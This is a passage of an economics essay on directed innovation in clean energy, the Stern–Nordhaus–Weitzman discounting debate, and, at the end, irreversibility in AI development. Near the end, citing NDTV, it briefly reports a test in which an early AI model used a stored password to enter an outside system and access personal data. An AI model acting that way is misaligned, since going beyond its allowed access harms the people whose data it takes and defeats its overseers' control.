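The balance between these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. If the dirty input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the clean one, buyers raise the ratio of clean to dirty inputs by about ε percent. When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements, which buyers mostly need together.

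Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, and ε is 3. The clean input then costs 59% more than the dirty one. This price effect doubles the relative profit from clean research, but the existing-knowledge effect halves it. These two effects always cancel in the model, so the difference in profit comes from market size. Most buyers choose the cheaper dirty input, so the clean sector has only about 40 workers for every 100 in the dirty sector, and clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research.

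Leaving aside the small effect of the current period's own inventions, the whole expression reduces to

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

When ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the more advanced sector attracts the researchers and gets further ahead. In the model, this continues until pollution causes an "environmental disaster", a point from which the environment cannot recover.

### How delay lengthens the subsidy

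A government can break this pattern by subsidising the profits from clean research. In the example, the subsidy has to raise those profits by about 154% to attract all the scientists. Dirty machines then stop improving, and if clean machines improve by 2% a year, they catch up after about 35 years. From then on, clean research pays without a subsidy.

If the government waits, the dirty machines improve by 2% a year during the delay.

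| Subsidy begins | Clean productivity at that date, as a share of dirty | First subsidy rate | Years of subsidy | Clean research pays by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 154% | 35 | In year 35 |
| In 10 years | 41% | 230% | 45 | In year 55 |
| In 20 years | 34% | 330% | 55 | In year 75 |

Each year of delay therefore postpones the end of the transition by two years, because the transition starts a year later and takes a year longer. The economy also grows more slowly during the transition, because scientists are improving the machines that it uses less. If the subsidy starts now, the economy needs about three years to grow as much as it otherwise would have in one. After a 20-year delay, it needs about five. Delay also adds damage from the extra carbon dioxide, and any coal plants built in the meantime lose value.

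A "temporary" subsidy may need to last several decades. If a new government ended it after 20 years, clean machines would still be only 74% as productive as dirty ones. Researchers would go back to the dirty sector, and the productivity gap would start to widen again.

A research subsidy does little about pollution from existing plants, so Acemoglu and colleagues combine it with a carbon tax. The tax cuts use of the dirty input at once. It also enlarges the market for clean machines, and in the example a tax of about 36% on the dirty input would redirect research without a subsidy. But it would raise the price of the input the economy still mostly depends on. In one version of their calibration, a government that uses only a tax needs an initial tax 40 times higher than one that also subsidises research. Across the versions they report, relying on the tax alone costs the equivalent of 1.0%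 to 3.2% of consumption.

### Weak substitutes

Emissions may not fall even when all research is clean. Better clean machines make the whole economy richer, which raises demand for both inputs. Use of the dirty input falls only if ε exceeds 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 with the paper's value of α.

When ε is above 1.5, buyers switch away from the dirty input faster than growth adds demand for it. With ε at 3, its use eventually falls by about 2% a year. When ε is between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes, and dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has moved to clean technology. With ε at 1.2, it eventually grows by 0.4% a year, or almost half over a century. A temporary subsidy cannot prevent a disaster then, so the government has to regulate permanently. Acemoglu and colleagues associate this answer with Stern. When ε is below 1, growth always requires more of the dirty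 input, so only an end to growth prevents the disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the Greenpeace answer.

### The calibration and the cost of delay

Acemoglu and colleagues set long-run growth at 2% a year, based the starting point on the world's energy supply in 2002–2006, and defined a disaster as 6°C of warming. They compared ε values of 3 and 10 rather than estimating ε. They discounted future well-being at either 0.1% a year, as in the Stern Review, or 1.5%, as in Nordhaus's work. The corresponding discount rate for money is higher, about 5.5% in Nordhaus's case.

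With ε at 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately under either discount rate, and clean inputs make up 90% of production within 30 years. With ε at 3 and the low discount rate, research also switches immediately, but clean inputs take more than a century to reach 90% of production. With ε at 3 and the higher discount rate, research switches only around year 50, and the temperature rises for about 300 years until it comes fairly close to the disaster level.

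The cost of delay is the percentage of consumption that people would give up in every period to have had the best policy from the start.

| Delay | ε = 10, rate 0.1% | ε = 10, rate 1.5% | ε = 3, rate 0.1% | ε = 3, rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the discount rate hardly affects the best policy when substitution is easy. But it strongly affects the cost of getting the policy wrong. With ε at 10, a ten-year delay costs about twelve times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. In the last column the cost is close to zero, partly because even the best policy would not redirect research for decades. Delay is therefore expensive only if the discount rate is low or substitution is very easy, and the large figures occur only when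 both are true.

The model also contains no uncertainty. The government knows how harmful pollution is, so it learns nothing by waiting. The table therefore leaves out the gain from better information, on which Pindyck's results depend.

### Evidence from car patents

The theory predicts that researchers respond to prices and that past research leads to more of the same kind. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested both predictions in the car industry. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they focused on those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan.

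Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers depend on different national markets, so two firms can face different fuel prices in the same year. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of fuel prices from that of industry-wide events. A firm whose markets had 10% higher fuel prices produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

They also found the predicted path dependence. Firms produced more clean patents if they had already worked on clean technology or were exposed to other inventors' clean research. Most of the industry's experience was in combustion engines, so the same tendency slowed the switch to clean technology. In their simulation, fuel prices had to rise about 40% above their 2005 level for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock within 15 years.

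This is good evidence that policy can change the direction of research, at least in one industry. It is weaker evidence that the change becomes permanent, because no government in the data raised fuel taxes, kept them high until clean research had taken the lead, and then removed them. Patents also don't cut emissions until somebody builds and sells cars that use them.

### Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries

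The costs of solar power, wind power and batteries have fallen, which is consistent with the theory. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost of onshore wind power fell by about 70%, to 3.4 cents. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in its 2025 survey, 8% less than a year earlier.

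Analysts often describe such declines with a learning curve, in which each doubling of total production lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. For solar modules the usual estimate is about 20%, so ten doublings would cut the cost by almost 90%. A government that buys expensive panels early cannot get the money back, but its purchases help make panels cheaper for all later buyers, much as early researchers help later ones in the 2012 model.

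Solar module costs fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributed about 60% of that fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. That share includes savings from private research, larger factories and production experience, on the assumption that policy had created most of the demand. Government-funded research accounted for a further share. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) attributed more than half of the decline in lithium-ion battery costs to public and private research. Climate policy deserves less credit for that decline, because much of the early demand came from makers of portable electronics.

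A learning curve can also exaggerate what subsidies achieve. Sales rise when costs fall for any reason, including progress in unrelated industries, but in a simple curve the whole fall counts as an effect of past sales. Nordhaus's *The Perils of the Learning Model* (2014) makes this objection. It applies less to the breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues, who started from physical causes such as the efficiency of the cell and the amount of silicon used.

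### How easily can clean energy replace dirty energy?

The most detailed criticism of the 2012 model is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* by Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), a comment on a version that circulated before publication. They later published *Modelling the redirection of technical change* (2014). They agree that a government should combine a carbon price with research subsidies, but they dispute the claim that such policies could work if they were temporary, with little loss of growth.

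Hourcade and colleagues first dispute the values chosen for ε. With the model's own starting figures, an ε of 3 means that people cut their use of dirty energy by about 1.5% when its price rises by 1%, and an ε of 10 means they cut it by 2.4%. Surveys of studies on petrol find a cut of only 0.3% to 0.6%. They infer from this that ε must be below 1. When they ran the model with ε at 0.5, no policy could control the climate without halting long-run growth, and the carbon tax rose from $350 to $1,000 a tonne within 30 years.

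The petrol studies are a poor guide to the long run, because most drivers in them could not buy a practical electric car. Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind clean energy that is easy to store and transport. A value of 0.5 would also make clean and dirty inputs complements, and in the model researchers would then move to the less advanced clean sector without any subsidy. But most research had in fact been dirty, and Hourcade and colleagues themselves ask why. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017) estimated ε from data on industries in 26 countries and found about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. Both estimates are above the threshold of 1.5 but far below 10, so the more cautious half of the delay table deserves more weight.

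Changing ε also changes how productive clean machines are at the start. Clean sources supplied only about 16% as much energy as fossil fuels. By the model's formulas, that ratio means clean machines began 40% as productive as dirty ones if ε is 3, but 76% as productive if ε is 10. The optimistic scenario therefore assumes both easy substitution and a much smaller initial productivity gap, which is why Hourcade and colleagues call the scenarios hardly comparable.

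### Carbon that disappears too quickly

In the 2012 model, the climate can also recover in decades instead of centuries. In the optimistic scenario, warming falls from 1.5°C to zero in about eighty years.

Hourcade and colleagues replaced this part of the model with one in which a quarter of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air forever. The carbon tax then never fell to zero, even with ε at 10. Separately, they lowered the disaster threshold from 6°C to 4°C, which halved the amount of carbon nature could absorb. With ε at 10, the tax started at about $40 a tonne instead of $10 and peaked at $100. With ε at 3, it started at about $200, reached $600 after a century and kept rising.

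These results undermine the claim that a carbon tax can be temporary. They weaken the claim about research subsidies much less, because the time clean technology needs to catch up does not depend on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that slower recovery would require a longer-lasting tax.

### Researchers taken from other work

The early years of the transition are expensive even in the optimistic case. When Hourcade and colleagues reran that case, growth fell from 2% to 0.5% a year in the first decade and stayed low for forty years, which they regard as politically unacceptable.

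The slump occurs because the clean and dirty inputs make up the model's whole economy. When the government moves every scientist to the clean side, progress stops in the much larger dirty side. In reality, energy research is a small part of all research, and software or medicine would keep improving while coal technology stood still, so the modeled slump is probably far too deep. But a more realistic model would have to account for where the additional clean researchers come from, because they might otherwise have developed new drugs.

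In *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp and Newell (2012) looked for such losses in American data and found no sign that more energy research drew resources away from other industries. Firms that patented more in alternative energy did patent less in other fields, but later inventors cited those firms' alternative-energy patents more often than their other patents, which suggests that the shift was worthwhile on average.

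Hourcade and colleagues also object that the model fixes the number of scientists and treats their time as the only input to research. When they let the government choose the number, and assumed that a tenth of the population now does research, the best policy moved 47% of people into research and growth reached 8.2% a year. They take such figures as a sign that the model's account of research is incomplete.

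A more technical problem is that, if ε is high, clean research may be profitable only if most other scientists also choose it, so the model can have several equilibria. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, criticises the framework for giving no reason to select one of them. The selection matters because a government that can convince scientists that everybody will switch needs a smaller subsidy than one that has to attract them individually.

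### Knowledge that crosses between sectors

In the basic model, progress in dirty technology doesn't help clean technology. In practice, drilling methods from the oil industry also help geothermal energy, and carmakers use much of what they know about bodies and brakes in electric cars.

If clean technology automatically gained half of each dirty improvement, the gap would widen by about 1% a year during a delay instead of 2%. In the example, waiting ten years would then add about five years to the subsidy rather than ten. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such spillovers in a footnote and say that their qualitative results still hold, provided that clean technology can eventually advance by building on its own knowledge. But the penalty for delay can still be much smaller than in their tables.

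### Energy-saving innovation

Some research makes polluting equipment more efficient instead of replacing it. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins showed in 1999 that American manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper when energy prices were stable and more efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s. Such research responds to prices as the theory predicts, but it helps keep the dirty technology in use, because a petrol car that uses less fuel is harder for an electric car to displace.

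Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a variant in which scientists can either raise a machine's productivity or reduce its pollution. Subsidies can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they lower long-run growth because they draw scientists away from improving productivity. The optimistic result therefore applies to technologies that replace fossil fuels, such as solar power with batteries, but not to scrubbers or better coal boilers, which need a policy for as long as anyone uses them.

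### Transitions without policy, and the case of shale gas

Derek Lemoine questioned whether the leading technology stays ahead until a government intervenes. In *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (2024), he assumes that machines and energy resources complement each other, as a steam engine and its coal do. Improving the engine is then worth less and less unless the supply of coal keeps up, so researchers may turn to another resource without government intervention. This model fits the history of energy better than permanent lock-in does, since coal overtook wood, and oil later overtook coal, without a plan to redirect research. It weakens the claim that clean technology can never overtake dirty technology without a subsidy. But a transition left to markets may still come too late to prevent much of the warming.

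In the 2012 model, if dirty production depends on a resource that becomes more expensive to extract, the rising price pushes researchers towards clean technology. A sudden abundance of fuel, such as the American shale gas boom, should have the opposite effect. Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous (2023) studied the boom in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, treating coal, gas and clean energy as three separate sources.

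Cheap gas lowered emissions at first because power companies burned less coal, but it also made clean research less profitable. In the paper's calibration, this loss of profitability pushes the American economy into a "fossil-fuel trap", in which innovation moves away from renewables and long-run emissions rise. The gas boom reduces welfare without further policy, but could have raised it substantially if combined with a carbon tax and larger clean subsidies. But American power companies can also buy panels and batteries improved by researchers and manufacturers in other countries, which should make such a trap easier to escape.

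## Stern, Nordhaus and Weitzman on discounting and catastrophe

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, which greatly affected the cost of delaying clean research, come from a dispute that began with the Stern Review in October 2006. Several leading economists accepted that carbon should have a price but rejected the Review's reasoning. They disagreed with it mainly about how much harm in the distant future should count today.

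The debate over the discount rate was implicitly also about irreversibility, because the rate determines how much permanence matters. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the rate implied by the Stern Review, Pindyck's formula for the lifetime damage from a ton of a pollutant gives 2.4 times as much harm for one that never decays as for one that decays by 2% a year. At 5.5%, close to Nordhaus's rate, the ratio is only 1.4.

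### The Ramsey rule

Both sides used a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which an analyst discounts people's well-being merely because they live later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. In this section, η stands for inequality aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar for someone twice as rich counts half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

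| | Pure time preference (ρ) | Inequality aversion (η) | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | Value today of $100 of damage in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $24.70 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $0.41 |

The last column uses continuous discounting, 100e^(−100r), and the two values differ by a factor of about 60. Most of Nordhaus's discount comes from expecting future people to be richer. With his numbers, they will be 7.4 times as rich in a century, which divides the value of a dollar by 55. Pure time preference divides it by another 4.5. With Stern's numbers, greater wealth divides the value by 3.7 and pure time preference by another 1.1.

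Both rates are simplifications. Stern's 1.3% growth rate is an average over his model's baseline, and Nordhaus's 5.5% is the return on capital in roughly the first fifty years of the 2007 version of DICE, after which it falls as growth slows.

The factor of 60 also exaggerates the disagreement about today's carbon price, because a tonne of carbon dioxide starts doing harm long before a century has passed. If the damage grows in line with consumption and the gas decays by 0.5% a year, a tonne's discounted lifetime damage equals 167 years of its present yearly damage with Stern's numbers and 25 years with Nordhaus's, a factor of about 7. Their published figures were somewhat further apart: the Stern Review put the harm at $85 a tonne if emissions continued unchecked, while Nordhaus's best policy started with a price of about $7.

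### Stern's case for strong early action

The Review estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent loss of at least 5% of world consumption, and perhaps 20% or more if a wider range of risks were included. Stabilising greenhouse gases at a tolerable level would cost about 1% of world output a year. Stern therefore wanted emissions to start falling soon and eventually fall to more than 80% below their 2006 level.

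Stern assumed that a person's well-being counts equally whenever that person is born. Ramsey had called discounting later well-being indefensible. Stern set ρ at 0.1% rather than zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to almost 10% over a century. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the well-being of someone born 46 years later counts half as much.

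Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignores "agent-relative ethics", a tradition going back to David Hume. On this view, people may care more about those close to them, as parents do about their own children, and so may give distant generations less weight. Beckerman and Hepburn think most people around the world hold something like this view. But the view is a better defence of giving little to strangers than of harming them, and a power plant's emissions are closer to harm than to a gift withheld.

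Other critics accepted a low ρ but questioned η. Partha Dasgupta pointed out that, in a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year, Stern's parameters would have people save 97.5% of their income for their descendants. The saving rate is (r − ρ)/(ηr), where r is the return on capital, so raising η from 1 to 2 halves it. Stern replied that this simple economy has no technical progress. If later generations will be richer anyway, there is much less reason to save for them. Including technical progress removes the absurd figure, but it doesn't show that 1 is the right value for η.

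Nordhaus offered a different test in his 2007 review. Suppose scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate that will cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards, forever. By Stern's method, people today should give up 56% of one year's consumption to remove it. If ρ were 1.5% and nothing else changed, they should give up about 0.4%. The larger answer is hard to accept, partly because the example makes removal a now-or-never choice. If people in 2150 could remove the wrinkle just as easily, nobody would need to pay in 2006, whatever the discount rate.

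Tol and Yohe (2006) thought a very low discount rate was debatable, but they called two other features of the Stern Review substandard analysis. In their view, the Review counted risk twice and assumed that people's vulnerability to climate change would stay constant for two centuries or more. A country that grows richer can usually afford better sea walls and hospitals, so the second criticism would weaken the damage estimate at any discount rate.

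### Nordhaus's case from market returns

Nordhaus chose values of ρ and η that made DICE reproduce the returns people earn on capital. He did not think economists should choose them from ethical principles. If a government spends $1 billion on emissions cuts that return 1.4% a year, people a century later will be about $4 billion better off. The same money invested at 5.5% would grow to about $245 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of climate damage.

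Nordhaus also showed that the argument does not depend on ρ alone. When he ran DICE with Stern's values for ρ and η, the best carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. He then kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η to about 3, so that the model again matched market returns, and the price fell almost back to its original level. A person can therefore give all generations equal weight and still arrive at Nordhaus's policy, if they expect later generations to be richer and care a lot about inequality.

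The comparison with an investment fund assumes that somebody keeps the fund intact for a century and pays it to the people who suffer the damage, which no institution can promise. There is also more than one market return, since safe government bonds have earned far less than company shares. *Discounting Nordhaus* questions whose preferences the market reveals. In classical growth theory, the owners of capital do the saving, so an economist who sets the planner's values from market returns gives the planner the capitalists' preferences.

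Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, says that much of the discounting literature makes analytical errors, partly because it overlooks problems with market information and partly because it pays too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters because the discount rate in the Ramsey rule depends on consumption growth. If warming made consumption shrink by 0.5% a year, Nordhaus's own parameters would give a discount rate of 1.5% − 1%, or 0.5%, which is below Stern's. A high η, which supports delay when future people are richer, would then strengthen the case for acting sooner because they would be poorer.

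Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, reach results like Stern's without his discount rate. Economic growth produces more mobile phones but no more clean rivers or rain-fed farmland, so the rivers and farmland become more valuable relative to phones. Suppose ordinary goods grow by 2% a year, environmental goods do not grow, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The relative value of environmental goods then rises by 4% a year. As long as environmental goods make up a small part of spending, this rise offsets most of a 5.5% discount rate, leaving an effective rate of 1.5% for environmental damage. At that rate, damage a century from now valued at $100 in today's prices has a present value of about $22, rather than $0.41. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to estimate for goods that people don't buy.

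### The policy ramp and later correction

Nordhaus judged the best policy to be a "policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and steep ones later. In his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, the carbon price starts at about $7 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2005, reaches roughly $25 in 2050 and rises to about $55 in 2100. Emissions are about 25% below the uncontrolled level in 2050 and 45% below it in 2100.

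The main DICE runs contain no learning and treat the climate and the damage as known from the start. The ramp is therefore not a plan to wait for information, and Nordhaus's carbon price doesn't include the quasi-option value of keeping capital flexible. The ramp slopes upwards because capital earns a high return now, while later generations will be richer, have better technology and face more damage. Nordhaus did expect later governments to adjust. He compared generations to relay runners, each passing on capital and hoping the next runner doesn't drop the baton.

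Stern's figures leave out learning too. The Review ran its climate model many times with different values for uncertain quantities, then averaged the results for fixed emission paths. This captures risk, but no government in the model changes course as it learns more. Stern addresses irreversibility in the accompanying text, arguing that each decade of delay adds to the stock of greenhouse gases and so raises the lowest level at which the world can afford to stabilise it.

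The dispute therefore says little about Pindyck's comparison between acting now and waiting to learn.

### Weitzman's two arguments

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, agreed with neither side. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), his best guess was 2% for ρ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 6%, slightly above Nordhaus's. But he also argued that the right rate is much more uncertain than economists usually suppose, and that this uncertainty favours lower rates for the distant future.

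If Stern's rate and Nordhaus's are equally likely to be correct, the expected value today of $100 in a century is about $12.50, the average of $24.70 at Stern's rate and $0.41 at Nordhaus's. The single rate that gives the same value is about 2.1%, well below the two rates' average of 3.45%. For $100 in 300 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.6%, because the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the expected value.

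His second argument was that the dispute concentrated on the wrong uncertainty. The Ramsey rule has a version for uncertain growth:

r = ρ + ημ − ½η²s²

Here μ is average growth and s is its yearly volatility. With η at 2 and volatility at 2%, the last term lowers the discount rate by only 0.08 percentage points, so ordinary fluctuations in growth hardly affect it. That calculation assumes economists know s. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2008) assumes they have to estimate it from a limited record, in which case the reduction in the discount rate can become unlimited.

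### The dismal theorem

The tail of a probability distribution covers its extreme outcomes. As outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls very quickly in a thin tail, such as that of the bell-shaped normal distribution, and much more slowly in a fat tail.

Weitzman (2011) illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted both a normal curve and a fat-tailed Pareto curve to a 50% chance that sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. If greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming is about 0.1% with the normal curve and 3.2% with the Pareto curve. The two curves describe the likely range almost equally well, so the choice between them rests on very little data.

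The expected loss is unlimited only if the tail is fat and the harm grows faster than the probability falls. In the usual formula for well-being, an extra dollar keeps gaining value as consumption approaches zero. The table uses invented probabilities and sets η to 2. Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar relative to its value today.

| Consumption left after the catastrophe | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Contribution | Fat tail: probability | Contribution |
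|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| One thousandth | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

With the thin tail, further rows add almost nothing and the total approaches 0.11. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Society should then be willing to give up any amount today to deliver one certain dollar to the future. The expected loss of well-being also has no limit, though its total rises more slowly.

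Weitzman's theorem shows that limited data can produce such a tail even when growth follows a normal distribution. Anyone who estimates volatility from a finite record must allow for the chance that the true value is higher than the estimate. Averaging over the possible volatilities turns the normal distribution into Student's t, whose tails shrink too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar. More data makes the middle of the distribution more precise, but no finite amount makes the tail thin. In a summary that The Old Canard (2014) quotes, Weitzman says this exposure "can never be fully learned away". Waiting for better science may therefore not reduce the uncertainty that matters most.

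An analyst has to impose a bound to get a finite answer. The bound can be a floor below which consumption cannot fall. In the table, the fat tail's total is 1.1 with a floor at one hundredth of today's consumption and 11.1 with a floor at one thousandth. The analyst can also limit how much well-being any catastrophe can destroy, so that the value of an extra dollar stops rising, or assign zero probability to outcomes beyond some point. Assuming a maximum temperature is enough only if the damage at that temperature is also bounded. Weitzman related his own bound to what people pay to reduce small risks of death, but he saw no good way to estimate the equivalent for civilisation as a whole.

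### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and fails in many plausible cases. One condition is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. This would oblige society to spend nearly everything on preventing an arbitrarily small chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid. Yet people accept small risks of their own death for modest gains.

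Nordhaus also tried extreme assumptions in DICE. Consumption collapsed only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply with temperature and governments failed to respond. The third condition is the important one for irreversibility, because a government that learns that sensitivity is high can cut emissions faster than planned, which removes part of the tail.

Weitzman doubted that the response would come in time, because much of the warming might be unavoidable by the time the danger was plain. Later evidence on persistence supports him on carbon dioxide already emitted and Nordhaus on emissions that haven't happened yet. Tipping points would make the problem Weitzman raised worse. The remaining risk of catastrophe depends on how early the warning comes and whether carbon removal or some emergency method of cooling the planet would work.

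Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). By 2011, he was much more committed to the basic ideas behind the theorem than to its technical form. Nobody should take the infinity literally, but replacing it with a bound does not solve the problem if the answer changes greatly with the bound. He also judged the chance of a climate disaster to be uncomfortably large compared with most other potential catastrophes, among which he listed asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

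This reply is persuasive as a criticism of precise cost-benefit results, but it gives much less guidance on what to do. If several catastrophes have fat tails, they all seem to deserve unlimited spending, and the theorem gives no way to divide a budget among them. Pindyck, writing in the same 2011 symposium, added that a strong policy can be justified without a fat tail. If well-being is bounded, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, depending on how likely the moderately bad outcomes are.

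Part of the climate tail has also thinned. The IPCC's sixth assessment gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range for climate sensitivity. If that leaves a 5% chance above 5°C, the same Pareto calculation gives about a 0.8% chance of warming exceeding 10°C at 700 parts per million, down from 3.2%. That chance is still far too large to ignore, but the drop suggests that scientists can learn something useful about the tail, even if they cannot eliminate it.

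### Where the positions stand now

Economists' views on discounting have moved closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's, though often not for Stern's reasons. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median long-term discount rate was 2%, and the median ρ was 0.5%. More than 90% found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable. At 2%, $100 of damage a century from now is valued at $13.50 today.

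Nordhaus's estimates have risen too. His DICE-2023 model, published with Lint Barrage, gives a social cost of carbon for 2020 of about $50 a tonne under the optimal policy, several times his 2008 starting price even after adjusting for inflation. Better climate science and higher damage estimates explain part of the rise. The result still depends heavily on the discount rate, and at a constant 2% the same model gives about $176. Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated an earlier version in 2020 and found that about three quarters of the experts' views on discounting would make the 2°C target economically optimal, and about a third would support 1.5°C.

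Stern, for his part, said in 2013 that he had underestimated the risks.

Estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen but have not converged. Kevin Rennert and colleagues put it at $185 a tonne in 2022, using a near-term discount rate of 2%. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar figure of $190 in 2023, with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. In 2024, Frances Moore and colleagues combined 147 studies with a survey of experts and got an average of $283, with a 90% range from $32 to $874. That range includes disagreement about damage as well as discounting, so much of it would remain even if experts agreed on a discount rate.

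The official status of these numbers depends on the country. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that prepared the American government's estimates and withdrew its work. In May 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a law plainly required them to include it. Leaving it out usually has the same effect on a cost-benefit calculation as setting it to zero. Germany's environment agency, by contrast, recommends about €300 a tonne for emissions in 2024 if ρ is 1%, and €880 if ρ is zero. It publishes both figures so that readers can see how much the ethical choice of ρ changes the estimate.

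Since 2009 the British government has valued emissions by what it costs to meet the national climate target, so its analysts don't have to discount damage over several centuries. Its 2021 guidance put the central value for 2020 at £241 a tonne. Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have defended this approach because a target can reflect extreme risks that damage models represent poorly. But whoever sets the target still has to decide how much weight to give to damage centuries from now.

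## What cannot be undone in AI development and in AI restraint

Weitzman included runaway computer systems in his list of possible catastrophes, but a government cannot decide from that alone whether to act now or wait. Pindyck's comparison can help it decide once someone has worked out what each term means for AI, where all the terms have rough counterparts.

| In the climate model | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the match is weak |
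|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Training, releasing and using capable systems | Harm depends on the kind of system more than on the amount of use |
| Stock of pollution | Copies nobody can recall, lost skills, power already gained | These have no common unit |
| Decay rate | How fast defences improve, skills return or rivals catch up | It can be high or close to zero, and people can change it |
| Sunk cost of the policy | Forgone cures and income, a lost lead, compliance spending | Most of it builds up over time instead of falling due on the first day |
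| Recoverable share | Whatever comes back when a restriction ends | It shrinks as the restriction gets longer |

### Published weights and hosted models

Training a language model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it works. If a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. The company can later delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers, so publication is effectively final.

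The harm those copies can do may still decline. A model that finds holes in software becomes less dangerous as programmers repair them, while one that helps people make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Two models equally dangerous on release can therefore differ greatly in the harm they eventually do, as an example with invented decay rates shows. By Pindyck's formula for lifetime damage, with a discount rate of 4%, harm that decays by 50% a year adds up to about 1.9 times its initial yearly level, and harm that decays by 2% a year adds up to almost 17 times that level, a ninefold difference.

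Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds about as much warming as the one before. But publishing another model's weights adds very little danger if the model is no better than those already in circulation, so the irreversible step is mostly the first release at each new level of capability.

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. In one security test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an early version of a model used a stored password to enter an outside system and accessed somebody's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. If thieves copy a hosted model's weights, the company can no longer withdraw the model either.

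### Dependence, power and control

Firms and schools can usually stop depending on AI, but not without some loss. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims department that costs €5 million a year with an AI service that costs €2 million. Rebuilding the department later would cost €10 million, or about €1.2 million a year if spread over ten years at 4% interest. The insurer would therefore keep the service until its price and the harm it does together exceed €6.2 million a year, rather than the €5 million the old department cost. This is a milder form of the lock-in seen with the coal plant. The lock-in is stronger if every insurer makes the same change, because after ten years few people may be left who can train new staff. A school could bring back handwritten essays within a year, but that would not help pupils who had already left without learning to write.

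Concentrated power can take much longer to reverse. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. Ten years is a reasonable guide for ordinary market power when the courts are independent of the company. If a company or a government used AI to gain control of the courts, the army or elections, it could block attempts to reverse its power. How long that power lasted would then depend on the people who benefit from it, unlike the rate at which carbon dioxide naturally leaves the atmosphere.

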